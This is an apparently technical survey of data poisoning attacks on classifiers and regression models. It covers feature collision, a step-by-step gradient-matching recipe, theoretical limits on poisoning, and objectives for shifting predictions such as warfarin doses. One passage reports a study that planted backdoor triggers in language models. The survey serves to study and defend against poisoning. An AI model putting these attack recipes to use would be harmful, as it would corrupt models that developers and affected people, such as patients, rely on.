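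The table gives the fall in test accuracy, in percentage points, when 3 poison points are added per 100 clean examples. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18 is a widely used 18-layer image classifier. The study did not run the 2017 attack on CIFAR-10 because it would have taken too long. The attack had already taken 2,153 hours against the MNIST convolutional network.

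| Data and model | Clean accuracy (%) | Wrong labels only | 2017 attack | 2022 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic classifier | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44 | 0.45 | not run | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 0.16 | not run | 5.54 |

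The attack more than doubled the error of ResNet-18, from 5.05% to 10.59%, but the network still classified about nine images in ten correctly, so an attacker who wanted to make it unusable would have failed. Adding more poison increased the error only modestly. Even when the attacker supplied as many images as the clean training set contained, accuracy fell by far less than 100 percentage points. The same number of wrongly labelled but otherwise unaltered images reduced the accuracy of the two MNIST networks by no more than 0.1 points.

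In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) asked whether the attacks were too weak or whether something limits the damage poisoning can do. They compared poisoning with an attacker who overwrites the model's parameters directly. Changing the parameters of the MNIST convolutional network by half their size lowered its accuracy by 24.8 points. The 2022 poisoning attack changed them by 74% of their size but lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. Damaging parameters therefore exist close to the clean ones, but an attacker who can only add data must make training produce them.

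Training can settle at target parameters w only if the gradients of the poison points there cancel those of the clean data. Lu and colleagues showed that this can require a minimum amount of poison. In logistic regression, let t be the score that the target model gives a poison point's label, positive if the model agrees with the label. Along the direction of w, the point contributes −t/(1 + eᵗ) to the gradient. If the clean data would move the model back from w, the attacker needs negative contributions to cancel their effect, and these come only from points whose labels the target model agrees with. But points that the model already fits well have small gradients, so a point's contribution never falls below about −0.28.

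If the clean data contribute a positive average c in the same direction, the attacker needs at least c/0.28 poison points per clean example to produce the target parameters, whichever points they choose. For c = 0.014, that is 5 poison points per 100 clean examples. Each target has its own threshold, so an attacker may find another destructive model that needs less poison. If c is negative and the features have no limits, there is no threshold.

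Lu and colleagues used the threshold to guide a refined attack, which they report significantly outperformed earlier ones on a range of data sets and models, so the 5.5 points for ResNet-18, a 2022 result, are not an upper limit. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a multi-class version of the threshold to attacks on single images. On CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 1%, such attacks made the classifier assign a chosen wrong label to a chosen image in 79% of trials on average. A deep network's resistance to an error-maximising attack is therefore weak evidence that it will resist an attacker with a narrower aim.

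### A limit that applies to every learner

Attack experiments test particular learning algorithms, and a better algorithm might always do better. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that there is a limit to this improvement in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). In their model, an attacker who knows everything about the learner replaces each training example, with a fixed probability β, by any example at all. They showed that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once β reaches

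β = ε/(1 + ε).

The proof constructs two different worlds that produce the same training data. Suppose 10% of all email mentions a certain lottery, and the learner must consider two possible rules. The first rule classifies lottery emails as spam, the second classifies them as legitimate, and the two agree about all other mail. Take 100 clean emails from the world where the first rule is true, 10 of which mention the lottery and are labeled "spam". The attacker adds 10 identical emails labeled "legitimate", so the learner now sees 10 lottery emails with each label.

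If the second rule is true instead, the attacker could add ten copies labelled "spam" and produce exactly the same training set. The learner cannot distinguish the two cases, so whichever rule it adopts will misclassify 10% of future mail in one of them. The attacker supplied 10 of the 110 training examples, a share of 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. In general, clean examples of the disputed kind make up a share (1 − β)ε of the training data. The attacker can match them if β is equally large, and solving β = (1 − β)ε gives the formula.

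With 3 poison points per 100 clean examples (p/n = 0.03), no learner can guarantee an error below 3%. The linear SVM trained on Enron did far worse, with its error rising by 32 percentage points. The limit describes the damage that even the best learner cannot rule out, and a particular algorithm can be much easier to mislead.

The increase for 1s and 7s, however, was only 2.4 points. The proof assumes the worst possible data, in which the disputed examples look the same in both worlds and nothing else reveals their true label. Lu and colleagues point out that most such theory concerns worst cases, while practical attacks have to work on real data. A linear classifier applies the same weights to every image of a handwritten digit, so an attacker usually can't change its answer for an arbitrary 3% of the 7s without working against the many clean images that resemble them.

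## Pushing a classifier toward a chosen wrong answer

As described earlier, an error-specific attacker relabels the validation examples and minimises the loss on the new labels. If t_k is the label the attacker wants for example x_k, the outer objective is

W(D′, θ*) = −(1/m) Σ ℓ(θ*; x_k, t_k).

This differs from running an error-generic attack on fewer examples, because the two objectives can rank attacks differently even on a single example. Suppose there are three labels, and two possible attacks produce poisoned models A and B. The table gives each model's label probabilities for one validation example and the resulting log-losses.

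| Model | True label | Target label | Other wrong label | Loss on true label | Loss on target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.30 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.43 |

The error-generic attacker prefers A because it has the higher loss on the true label, while the error-specific attacker prefers B because it has the lower loss on the target label. Both models misclassify the example, but A scores the two wrong labels about equally.

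The gradients explain the disagreement. A multiclass classifier usually computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the clean model gives the true, target and other labels probabilities of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. For the log-loss, the error-generic gradient with respect to the three scores is (−0.20, +0.05, +0.15), so the attack raises the other wrong label's score three times as strongly as the target label's. The error-specific gradient is (−0.80, +0.95, −0.15), which raises the target label's score and lowers the other two. An error-generic attack therefore tends to push each example toward whichever wrong label already has the highest probability.

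With two classes there is only one wrong label, and its probability is one minus that of the true label. On a single example, maximising the loss on the true label therefore ranks any two models in the same order as minimising the loss on the wrong label. Muñoz-González and colleagues call error-specific attacks plausible only for problems with more than two classes. Over several examples, the two surrogate losses can still favour different attacks. In the earlier illustration with ten validation examples, maximising the loss on the true labels selected an attack that caused one mistake over an attack that caused three. If the attacker gives all ten examples the wrong label and minimises the loss, the attack with three mistakes is selected, because its average loss is 1.77 and that of the other attack is 2.07. Both attackers want the same mistakes here, so the disagreement comes entirely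 from the surrogate losses.

### Turning 8s into 3s

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the error-specific objective by trying to make a logistic classifier classify handwritten 8s as 3s. They used ten random splits of MNIST, each with 1,000 images for training, 4,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. The attacker's validation set contained only 8s, relabelled as 3s. The poison images started as copies of 3s labelled "8" and 8s labelled "3", and the attack then optimised their pixels.

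With 40 poison images (a poisoning rate of just under 4%), the error on 8s rose from about 20% to about 50%, and the classifier labelled most of the newly misread 8s as 3s. The error on 3s rose slightly, and the error on the other digits hardly rose. The classifier was weak even before the attack, with only 1,000 training images and an error of about 20% on 8s.

An attack's collateral error is the change it causes in predictions it was not aimed at. Here the collateral error was small even though nothing in W protected the other digits. That may be because the attack only had to move the boundary between two of the ten classes. An attacker who needs the other digits to stay accurate can add them to the validation set with their true labels, though this makes the optimisation problem harder.

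### Attacks on a whole class

In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao (2020) tried to make a deep network assign as many images as possible to a single "supplanter" class. They also tried to make a network misclassify a "victim" class while keeping its accuracy on the other classes. They call the first attack error-generic and the second error-specific, which nearly reverses the definitions of Muñoz-González and colleagues. Under those definitions, the supplanter attack is error-specific because it requires a particular output. The victim attack is closer to error-generic because any wrong answer counts as success, although it targets only one class of inputs.

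Both attacks use a shortcut instead of solving the two-level problem. To move trucks into the "airplane" class, for example, the attacker changes the pixels in a picture of a truck so that the network's score for "truck" rises and its score for "airplane" falls, then labels the picture "airplane". Zhao and Lao reason that a picture so unlike an airplane forces training to expand the airplane class as far as possible. For the victim attack, they also add correctly labelled pictures from every other class, altered to look more typical of their class. These pictures keep the other classes in place, so the attacker uses much of the poison to limit collateral error.

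On CIFAR-10, the victim attack lowered the accuracy on trucks by 51 percentage points, and no other class lost more than 5.3 points. Relabelling truck pictures lowered it by only 8 points. But half of the images in the training set were poison, and the attacker chose their labels. The poisoned set of about a thousand images also only updated a network that was already trained.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Zhao and Lao added 100 poison images to 1,000 clean ones. Accuracy on the victim class fell by 62 points, but accuracy on the other classes was harder to keep steady. In their most dramatic result, a network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75% to 7% after they updated it on a single poison image and no clean data. These experiments show that an attacker with a great deal of control can target a class, but they provide little evidence about what an attacker who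 supplies 1% of the data could do.

### Feature collision

The narrowest attacks target one input, such as a particular photograph. An attacker who controls the labels can simply add the photograph to the training set with the wrong label, and a flexible network will memorise it. The research therefore concentrates on clean-label attacks, whose poison images must pass as correctly labelled. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a scanner that classifies pictures of luggage. The attacker wants the scanner to pass one particular bag and can alter a few training pictures, but human inspectors look at all of them.

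Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, solved this problem with feature collision. The last layer of an image network works on a list of numbers that the earlier layers have computed from the picture. Call this list f(x). The attacker picks a target picture t, say of a fish, and a base picture b from the class that the fish should end up in, say a dog. The poison image p is the picture x that minimises

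‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term makes the picture resemble the fish in the features that the last layer receives. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, and β sets the balance between the two. The search starts from the dog picture and repeats two steps, first changing the pixels a little to bring the features closer to the fish's, then taking a weighted average of the result and the original dog picture.

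A person who sees the finished image labels it "dog". The clean network would classify it as a fish, because its features are almost the same as the real fish's. When the developer retrains the last layer, the boundary between the classes moves to put the poison image on the dog side, and the real fish ends up on that side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this by training only the last layer of a ready-made network on 900 dog images and 900 fish images. Developers often adapt networks this way, a practice called transfer learning. The researchers targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn, using one poison image each time, and every attack succeeded. The network's overall accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and never by more than 0.4, so a routine accuracy check would not reveal the attack.

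The 100% success rate depends on the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that attackers can't generally expect 100% success in transfer learning.

Retraining the whole network makes the attack much harder, because the earlier layers can undo the collision. In a test with an airplane as the target and a frog as the base, retraining changed those layers so that the poison image's features were again close to those of other frogs, and the final boundary hardly moved. Shafahi and colleagues then blended a faint copy of the target into each poison image and used about 50 of them. This raised the success rate to as much as 60%, though the network still started from pretrained weights.

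The attacker also needs to know f, and two networks can compute very different features from the same picture. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore optimise the poison images against several networks at once, so that the images surround the target in each network's feature space.

### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues worked with the training gradient instead, which involves every layer. If the attacker could add the target with the wrong label, that example would contribute a gradient g at each training step and pull the parameters toward the wrong answer. The attack makes correctly labelled images produce a gradient in nearly the same direction. It runs as follows:

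1. Train a network on clean data and hold its parameters θ fixed.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss on the target picture with the label the attacker wants.
3. Choose a small number of training images that already carry that label, and add a slight random disturbance to each.
4. Compute p, the sum of the gradients that these images produce with their own, correct labels.
5. Change the pixels to reduce B = 1 − (g · p)/(‖g‖ ‖p‖), and undo any change larger than a fixed limit per pixel.
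6. Repeat the last two steps many times, restart from other random disturbances, and keep the set of images with the lowest B.

The fraction in B is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so B is zero when they point in the same direction. Each time the attacker computes p, they randomly shift, crop or mirror the poison images, because developers commonly do the same during training and the disturbance must still work afterwards.

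A small training step along −p changes the loss on the target by about −η(g · p), where η is the step size. If the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees, the step makes the wrong answer more likely. The developer's actual step also includes the gradients of the clean images, which can counteract the poison. The attacker matches the gradients at only one setting of θ, but training passes through many, so the method relies on the gradients staying roughly matched throughout training.

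Gradient matching takes far less computation than an earlier attack called MetaPoison, which followed a few training steps through 24 networks. According to Geiping and colleagues, MetaPoison took as much computation as 8,893 passes over the training data, while gradient matching needs one trained network and roughly one further pass. This made it practical to attack a network trained from scratch on all of ImageNet. Changing 0.1% of the images, with each pixel moving by less than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, was enough to make a 34-layer network misclassify a chosen photograph, in one example labelling an otter as a Labrador.

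Matching only the direction ignores the poison gradient's length. Suppose g = (3, 4). A poison gradient of (0.3, 0.4) points in the same direction, so B = 0, but a training step along it lowers the loss on the target by only 2.5η. A gradient of (4, 3) has B = 0.04 and lowers the loss by 24η. *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?* (Chen, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) therefore multiplies B by the squared distance between the two gradients, so that the attack also accounts for their lengths.

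Chen and colleagues compared the methods on a common benchmark, in which the attacker alters 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel by at most 8, and the developer trains from scratch. The attacker prepares the poison images on ResNet-18, so the other two columns show how well the attack transfers to networks the attacker did not use. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Method | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
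|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient matching, direction only | 45 | 36 | 8 |
| Gradient matching, direction and distance | 52 | 42 | 20 |

Feature collision succeeds every time in one experiment and almost never in the other, so a targeted attack's success rate means little without a description of how the developer trains the model.

### Easy and hard targets

Success also varies widely between targets, which an average doesn't show. The 79% success rate that Xu and colleagues reported, mentioned earlier, comes from gradient matching against 100 pictures of planes. They attacked each picture with each of the nine wrong labels as the goal and ran every attack eight times. All eight attempts succeeded for 59% of the picture-label pairs, while three or fewer succeeded for 17% of them.

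To predict which pictures are hard to attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks for 40 passes each and recorded how often each picture received its true label during training. The attack succeeded 47% of the time against the 50 planes that the networks recognised most consistently and 94% of the time against the 50 they recognised least consistently. It succeeded 22% of the time against one car that the networks almost always recognised, and 99% of the time against another that they almost never recognised.

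In 1,135 of 9,000 combinations, the clean model already gave the label the attacker wanted, so these easy targets needed no attack. Xu and colleagues removed these combinations before comparing target labels, but any that remain in the comparison of easy and hard planes would inflate the higher figure. They don't affect the finding that consistently recognised pictures resist the attack about half the time.

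This record helps predict whether an attack will succeed even when the network's confidence at the end of training does not. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of planes that the finished network classified correctly with more than 99% confidence on average. The attack succeeded 47% of the time against those with the steadier training record and 91% of the time against those with the less steady one. The average success rate also depended on the label the attacker chose, ranging from 57% to 74% for planes and from 67% to 93% for ships.

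A smaller budget widens the gap between easy and hard targets. With 1% of the data poisoned, gradient matching succeeded against nearly all dogs, whether or not the networks had recognised them consistently. With 0.1% poisoned, it succeeded 26% of the time against the consistently recognised dogs and 66% of the time against the rest.

The training record predicts less well for individual pictures than these group averages suggest. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, the prediction failed. For one target label, the attack succeeded 66% of the time against the pictures predicted to be hardest to attack and 25% against those predicted to be easiest. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the networks not having learned the classes well.

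They recommend judging attacks by the hardest targets, which they call the worst case, though it is the worst case for the attacker. A developer has more reason to worry about the easiest targets, especially if the attacker can choose among many, and Xu and colleagues advise defenders to protect those first.

### Targets that change their appearance

Single-image attacks are designed for an attacker who has the exact picture the model will later receive, but a real stop sign or suitcase looks different from every angle. Chen and colleagues tested whether an attack prepared with some photographs of a car would work on other photographs of the same car, and whether one prepared with photographs of some birds would work on other birds of the same species. They altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changing each pixel value by at most 16, and trained four kinds of network from scratch.

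| Network | Cars, direction only | Cars, direction and distance | Birds, direction only | Birds, direction and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 30% | 76% | 14% | 51% |
| VGG11 | 75% | 84% | 47% | 62% |
| ResNet-18 | 82% | 90% | 60% | 71% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 67% | 82% | 37% | 65% |

The attacks generalise, and the combined objective helps most where matching the direction alone works worst. Birds of one species vary more than views of one car, and the attack succeeds less often against the birds. The networks' overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case, so widening the target from a single picture to an object added little error on other images.

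The results still depend on how the developer trains the model. When the attacker expected random shifts and crops but the developer did not use them, the success rate of the combined attack on ResNet-18 fell from 90% to 34%. Chen and colleagues also found that the attack needs a pixel limit of at least 8 to work acceptably.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker does not have to predict what the target will look like, because they can add a trigger to any input they want the model to get wrong. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted such triggers in language models for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that the attack needed nearly the same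 number of poison documents in every case. The required poisoning rate therefore fell by a factor of about 40 from the smallest training set to the largest. The attack makes the model respond with gibberish only to prompts that contain the trigger, but it does not aim for a particular response, since any gibberish will do. NIST would class it as an integrity attack because it is a backdoor, yet its effect is a denial of service for the chosen prompts.

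### How many labels an attacker must change

An attack's success rate does not show how well a better attack could do. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) look for limits that hold for every attacker who can only flip the training labels of a two-class linear classifier. They define a data set's robustness for a given target as the smallest number of flips that allows some linear classifier to fit all the resulting labels and give the target the attacker's label. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so they compute bounds on it instead.

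For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target with the attacker's label, train a classifier, and count the original examples that it gets wrong. If the attacker flips those labels, the classifier fits every example, so the attacker never needs more flips. For the lower bound, they divide the training set into small parts, find the exact minimum number of flips for each part, and add up the results. The best classifier for the whole set makes at least the minimum number of errors on each part, so the sum cannot exceed the number of flips the attacker needs.

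Across 15 data sets, the average upper bound on the number of flips needed ranged from about 1% of the training labels, for distinguishing handwritten 4s from 0s, to about 31%, for loan applications. Flipping two labels out of more than a thousand made a linear classifier label a particular 0 as a 4. The lower bounds were often close to zero. For census records, the average lower bound was 87 flips and the average upper bound was 2,542, out of 80,136 labels, so the true number is very uncertain.

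An attack with as many flips as the upper bound may still fail, because the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exist, and ordinary training may settle on a different one. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels and retrained, the classifier gave targets in the digit data the attacker's label only 17% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for a collection of tweets. The count also includes training examples that a linear classifier would get wrong without any attack, so a high count may reflect data that are hard to fit rather than hard to poison.

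### What the best learner can guarantee

The limit proved by Kearns and Li concerns a learner's overall error. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who knows which test example the learner will face and poisons the training data for that example alone. The learner does not know the example in advance. Its error is now the probability that a randomly drawn test example is one on which such an attacker can make it fail. If some rule in the learner's repertoire is always right, the smallest error the learner can guarantee is proportional to

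d × η,

where η is the share of the training set that the attacker replaces and d is the VC dimension of the repertoire. The VC dimension measures how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of examples to which the rules can assign every possible combination of labels.

An example with email shows why d appears. Suppose there are ten rare kinds of message, each making up 0.9% of all mail, and the rules the filter considers include every possible labelling of the ten kinds. The attacker may replace 1% of the 10,000 training emails, or 100. Each rare kind appears about 90 times, so an attacker who knows that the test message belongs to the seventh kind can replace every example of that kind with ordinary mail. The learner then has no information about how to label the seventh kind. If the true labels are as unpredictable as coin tosses, it will mislabel the test message half the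 time.

The attacker can do this for whichever rare kind comes up. Together the ten kinds make up 9% of mail, so the error is about 4.5%. Twenty such kinds would double it. An untargeted attacker must choose one poisoned training set for all future mail and can hide only one kind, which gives an error of 0.45%. The strategy in the Kearns–Li proof does better, but its limit at this poisoning rate is only about 1%.

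More flexible rules do not raise the untargeted limit in the same way. A learner can pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. The true rule disagrees only with poisoned examples, which are at most a share η of the training set, so the chosen rule disagrees with no more than that share. It can also be wrong about the clean examples that the attacker replaced, which adds at most another η. Given enough data, its overall error therefore stays near or below 2η for any d.

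For a linear classifier, d is the number of features plus one. The Spambase filters described earlier use 54 features, so d = 55. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the untargeted error need not exceed about 2%, while d × η is 0.55. The exact targeted limit depends on a constant factor and, like the Kearns–Li limit, applies to the worst possible data. It also assumes that a perfect rule exists. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) examines the more realistic case in which every available rule makes some mistakes.

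## Why the objectives change when the model predicts a number

The attacks on classifiers described so far all rely on labels from a finite list. The attacker can flip a label, count the wrong answers, or choose which wrong label the model should give. These steps all have to change when the model predicts a number, such as a dose or an interest rate. Training is still the inner problem, but the attacker has to choose the poison points' responses and the outer objective differently.

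### A response has no opposite

In binary classification, each example has only one wrong label, but in regression any number other than the correct one is wrong, so an attacker who copies a training example must choose what response to give the copy. Jagielski and colleagues tried two rules for responses scaled to between 0 and 1. Inverse flipping replaces y with 1 − y, and boundary flipping rounds 1 − y to 0 or 1.

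| Original response | Inverse flipping | Boundary flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 or 1, depending on how the software rounds |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Inverse flipping barely changes responses near the middle of the range and leaves a response of 0.5 unchanged. Such a point can also stall the gradient search. For ordinary least squares, Jagielski and colleagues derive a gradient proportional to the gap between the poisoned and clean models' predictions at the poison point. A single poison point that lies on the clean line doesn't move the line, so both the gap and the gradient are zero. Boundary flipping moves every response by at least 0.5, and it was usually the better way to start the search in their experiments.

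*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* describes a third rule, Flip, which also determines which records to copy. The attacker measures how far each response is from the more distant end of the feasible range, picks the records with the largest distances, and moves their responses to that end. A response of 0.95 can drop by 0.95, to 0, so the attacker would choose it before a response of 0.6. The features stay the same, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the model.

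If the only responses are 0 and 1, inverse and boundary flipping give the same result. Jagielski and colleagues tested this case by attacking regression models trained to separate harmless PDF files from malicious ones. As they expected, their new attack did about as much damage as the older classification attack it was based on. On other data sets the new attack did more damage, largely because it could choose responses freely.

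An attacker can also treat the response as one more feature and optimise it with the others. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) proposes extending its attack to regression this way, but presents the method only for two-class classification. The attacker first picks a target model, then adds points that bring the trained model close to it. Treating the response as a feature lets the attacker adjust the poison points, but the attacker still has to decide what the target model should predict.

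Because a regression model has no list of labels to choose from, researchers also measure an attack's success differently. In *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2024) study backdoors in networks that estimate, for example, where a person is looking. For a classifier, researchers would report the share of triggered pictures that receive the chosen label. Du and colleagues instead report the average distance between the network's outputs and the chosen output. A smaller distance means a better attack, but there is no particular distance at which the attack counts as successful.

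### The size of an error counts

Suppose we compare two attacks on the same five predictions. The first makes every prediction wrong by 1. The second makes one prediction wrong by 5 and leaves the other four exactly right.

| Measure | Five errors of 1 | One error of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong predictions | 5 | 1 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | 1 | 5 |

An attacker who wants to maximise the number of wrong predictions prefers the first attack, and one who wants to maximise the MSE prefers the second. The attacks are equally good under mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them. "Maximum error" therefore has no definite meaning until the attacker chooses a loss.

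In classification, the attacker's log-loss objective is only a substitute for the error rate, which researchers can measure by counting mistakes. In regression, the MSE is usually both the attacker's objective and the researchers' measure of damage. Whether it reflects the actual harm depends on how people use the predictions.

Experiments on warfarin doses show how much the choice matters. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* reports the mean absolute error and the share of patients whose predicted dose is acceptable, meaning within 20% of the right one. The attacker supplied 2% of the data, about as much as each of the data set's 59 contributors did on average. The table gives the results for four models, including Lasso, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and Huber regression, a linear method that gives large errors less influence than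 squared error does.

| Model | Mean absolute error, clean | Mean absolute error, poisoned | Change in acceptable doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 8.49 | 11.20 | −22% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | −11% |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | −14% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | +1% |

Support vector regression lost more acceptable doses than the neural network, even though its error rose by only 15% and the neural network's by 23%. With Huber regression, the average error and the number of acceptable doses both rose slightly. These changes are too small to mean much by themselves, but they show that one measure can get worse while the other improves.

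The objectives can conflict partly because the 20% tolerance is relative to the right dose, whereas absolute and squared errors are not. In the warfarin study by Jagielski and colleagues, the models trained on clean data predicted less than 15.5 mg a week for a tenth of patients and more than 52.5 mg for another tenth. An error of 5 mg is 32% of a 15.5 mg dose but less than 10% of a 52.5 mg dose. The squared error is 25 in both cases, so an attacker who maximises the MSE has no reason to target the patient with the lower dose, for whom the error matters more.

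Size also affects when an attack is finished. Du and colleagues point out that a classifier's final step, picking the label with the highest score, hides everything else about the scores. Once the attacker's label has the highest score, raising that score further doesn't change the answer. A regression model has no such step, so every change in its internal values can change the prediction.

### Squared error has no ceiling

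A classifier's error rate stops at 100%, but in regression the errors themselves can grow without limit.

The toy dose predictor from the first section gives every patient the same dose. If the poison record's dose y is limited to 10 mg, the attacker can raise the MSE from 0.5 to at most 1.94. With a limit of 100 mg, the attacker can make the model predict 23.2 mg, which raises the MSE to about 369. With a limit of 1,000 mg, the MSE can reach about 39,700. Without a limit, there is no best attack, because a larger y always does more damage.

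The toy predictor is an average, and averages are easy to distort. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes this using the breakdown point, the share of values someone must change to shift a statistic as far as they like. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because changing one value is enough, while the median has a breakdown point of 50%.

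An error-maximising attack on regression therefore needs a feasible range for the responses as well as the features. The range also helps the poison points avoid suspicion. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* notes that a room temperature of −400 °C or an extreme dose would arouse suspicion. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) return features and responses to a bounded range after every step of their attack, partly to avoid obvious poison points.

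The measured damage depends on this range, so results from studies with different ranges are hard to compare. Jagielski and colleagues use the range that the training data cover, so a single extreme but genuine record gives the attacker more room. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2026) divide the MSE by the average squared response in the test data, which makes results for different data sets easier to compare. For reference, a model that always predicts zero scores exactly 1 on this scale. But the division doesn't remove the effect of the feasible range on the attack.

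An attacker who aims for a particular value depends less on the range. In the first section, the attacker who wanted a dose of exactly 4.6 mg chose y = 7. Raising the limit from 10 mg to 1,000 mg would not change that choice, because y = 7 already gives the desired dose. The squared distance from that dose is then zero, and no other choice of y can make it smaller.

### Direction, value and tolerance

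A warfarin dose that is too high and one that is too low by the same amount have the same squared error, but the first can cause bleeding and the second can cause clotting. An attacker who maximises the squared error for a chosen patient pushes the predicted dose in whichever direction gives the larger error, regardless of which harm results.

In the toy example, a poison record between 0 and 10 mg can move the predicted dose anywhere between 3.2 and 5.2 mg. The largest possible error is an overdose of 1.2 mg for a patient whose right dose is 4 mg, but an underdose of 1.2 mg for a patient whose right dose is 4.4 mg. The direction switches at 4.2 mg, halfway between the two extremes. An attacker who wants to cause bleeding would therefore underdose many patients by maximising the error.

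To control the outcome, the attacker must include it in the objective. Let x_t be the chosen patient's features, y_t the right dose and f(x_t) the poisoned model's prediction. The table lists four possible aims and, for each, an outer objective W that the attacker maximises.

| Aim | Outer objective W |
|---|---|
| Any large error | (f(x_t) − y_t)² |
| A large overestimate | f(x_t) − y_t |
| A prediction close to y* | −(f(x_t) − y*)² |
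| A prediction between l and u | minus the squared distance from f(x_t) to the interval, which is zero inside it |

Ma and colleagues call the first kind of objective label-aversion and the third label-targeting. They also describe parameter-targeting, in which the attacker wants the trained parameters to be close to values it has chosen. In a linear model, for example, the attacker might try to drive the weight of one feature to zero, so that the feature no longer affects the predictions.

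The second objective isn't squared, because squaring would remove the direction. Like the first, it needs a feasible range, since a linear model's prediction can keep rising as the poison responses rise. The fourth objective includes a tolerance, so once the prediction is inside the interval, the attacker gains nothing by moving it further and can use any remaining freedom to make the poison points less conspicuous. Defenders also have to specify which changes in a prediction matter to them. Hammoudeh and Lowd, who study guarantees for individual predictions, have the user set a lower limit, an upper limit or both.

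These possibilities change what "error-specific" means. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues considered error-specific attacks on classifiers plausible only with more than two classes. In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues applied the term to regression, defining an error-specific attack as one that aims for a specific type of error, such as overestimating the response. Their own experiments, however, are error-generic. Muñoz-González and Emil Lupu worked on both papers.

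The two statements don't conflict, because regression has even more possible wrong answers than classification with many classes. But the later definition is broader, because an overestimate can be any number above the right one, whereas under the 2017 definition the attacker chose one wrong class for each example. The closest equivalent for a program that reads digits would be an attack that makes it read 4s as any digit from 5 to 9.

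Specificity in regression is therefore a matter of degree. An attacker may want any error, any overestimate, an overestimate of at least 20%, or a prediction of exactly 4.6 mg. Calling an attack "error-specific" is of little use to a defender without the direction of the intended error, the target value or the tolerance.

### Does a threshold turn regression back into classification?

One might object that these differences disappear once someone acts on the prediction. Jagielski and colleagues observe that regression can be used for classification by converting the predicted numbers into labels. If a lender refuses every applicant whose predicted risk of default exceeds 10%, the applicant sees only "accepted" or "refused". An attacker could then use the methods for two-class classification and ignore the numbers.

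For decisions with a fixed cut-off, the objection is largely right. An attacker who wants the lender to accept an applicant with a predicted risk of 11% only has to lower the prediction by one percentage point. Lowering it to 2% would bring no further benefit. An attacker who wants as many wrong decisions as possible should concentrate on applicants near the cut-off, even if this has little effect on the MSE. Hammoudeh and Lowd also use the idea for defence, converting guarantees for classifiers into guarantees that a predicted number will stay on one side of a limit.

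But many predictions have no cut-off. A doctor who follows the warfarin model gives the patient the predicted amount, so 6 mg and 12 mg are different treatments even if both exceed the right dose. The 20% tolerance misses this difference, because it counts a dose 21% too high and one 200% too high as the same mistake. Likewise, a guarantee about one limit doesn't restrict how far beyond it the prediction may go once the guarantee fails.

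Dividing the range into many small classes preserves more of the information but creates other problems. If each class covers 1 mg, doses of 4.9 and 5.1 mg belong to different classes, even though they are closer together than 4.1 and 4.9 mg, which belong to the same one. An ordinary classification loss also ignores the order of the classes. If the right class is 4 to 5 mg, the log-loss depends only on the probability the model gives that class, so it is the same whether the remaining probability falls on 5 to 6 mg or on 50 to 51 mg.

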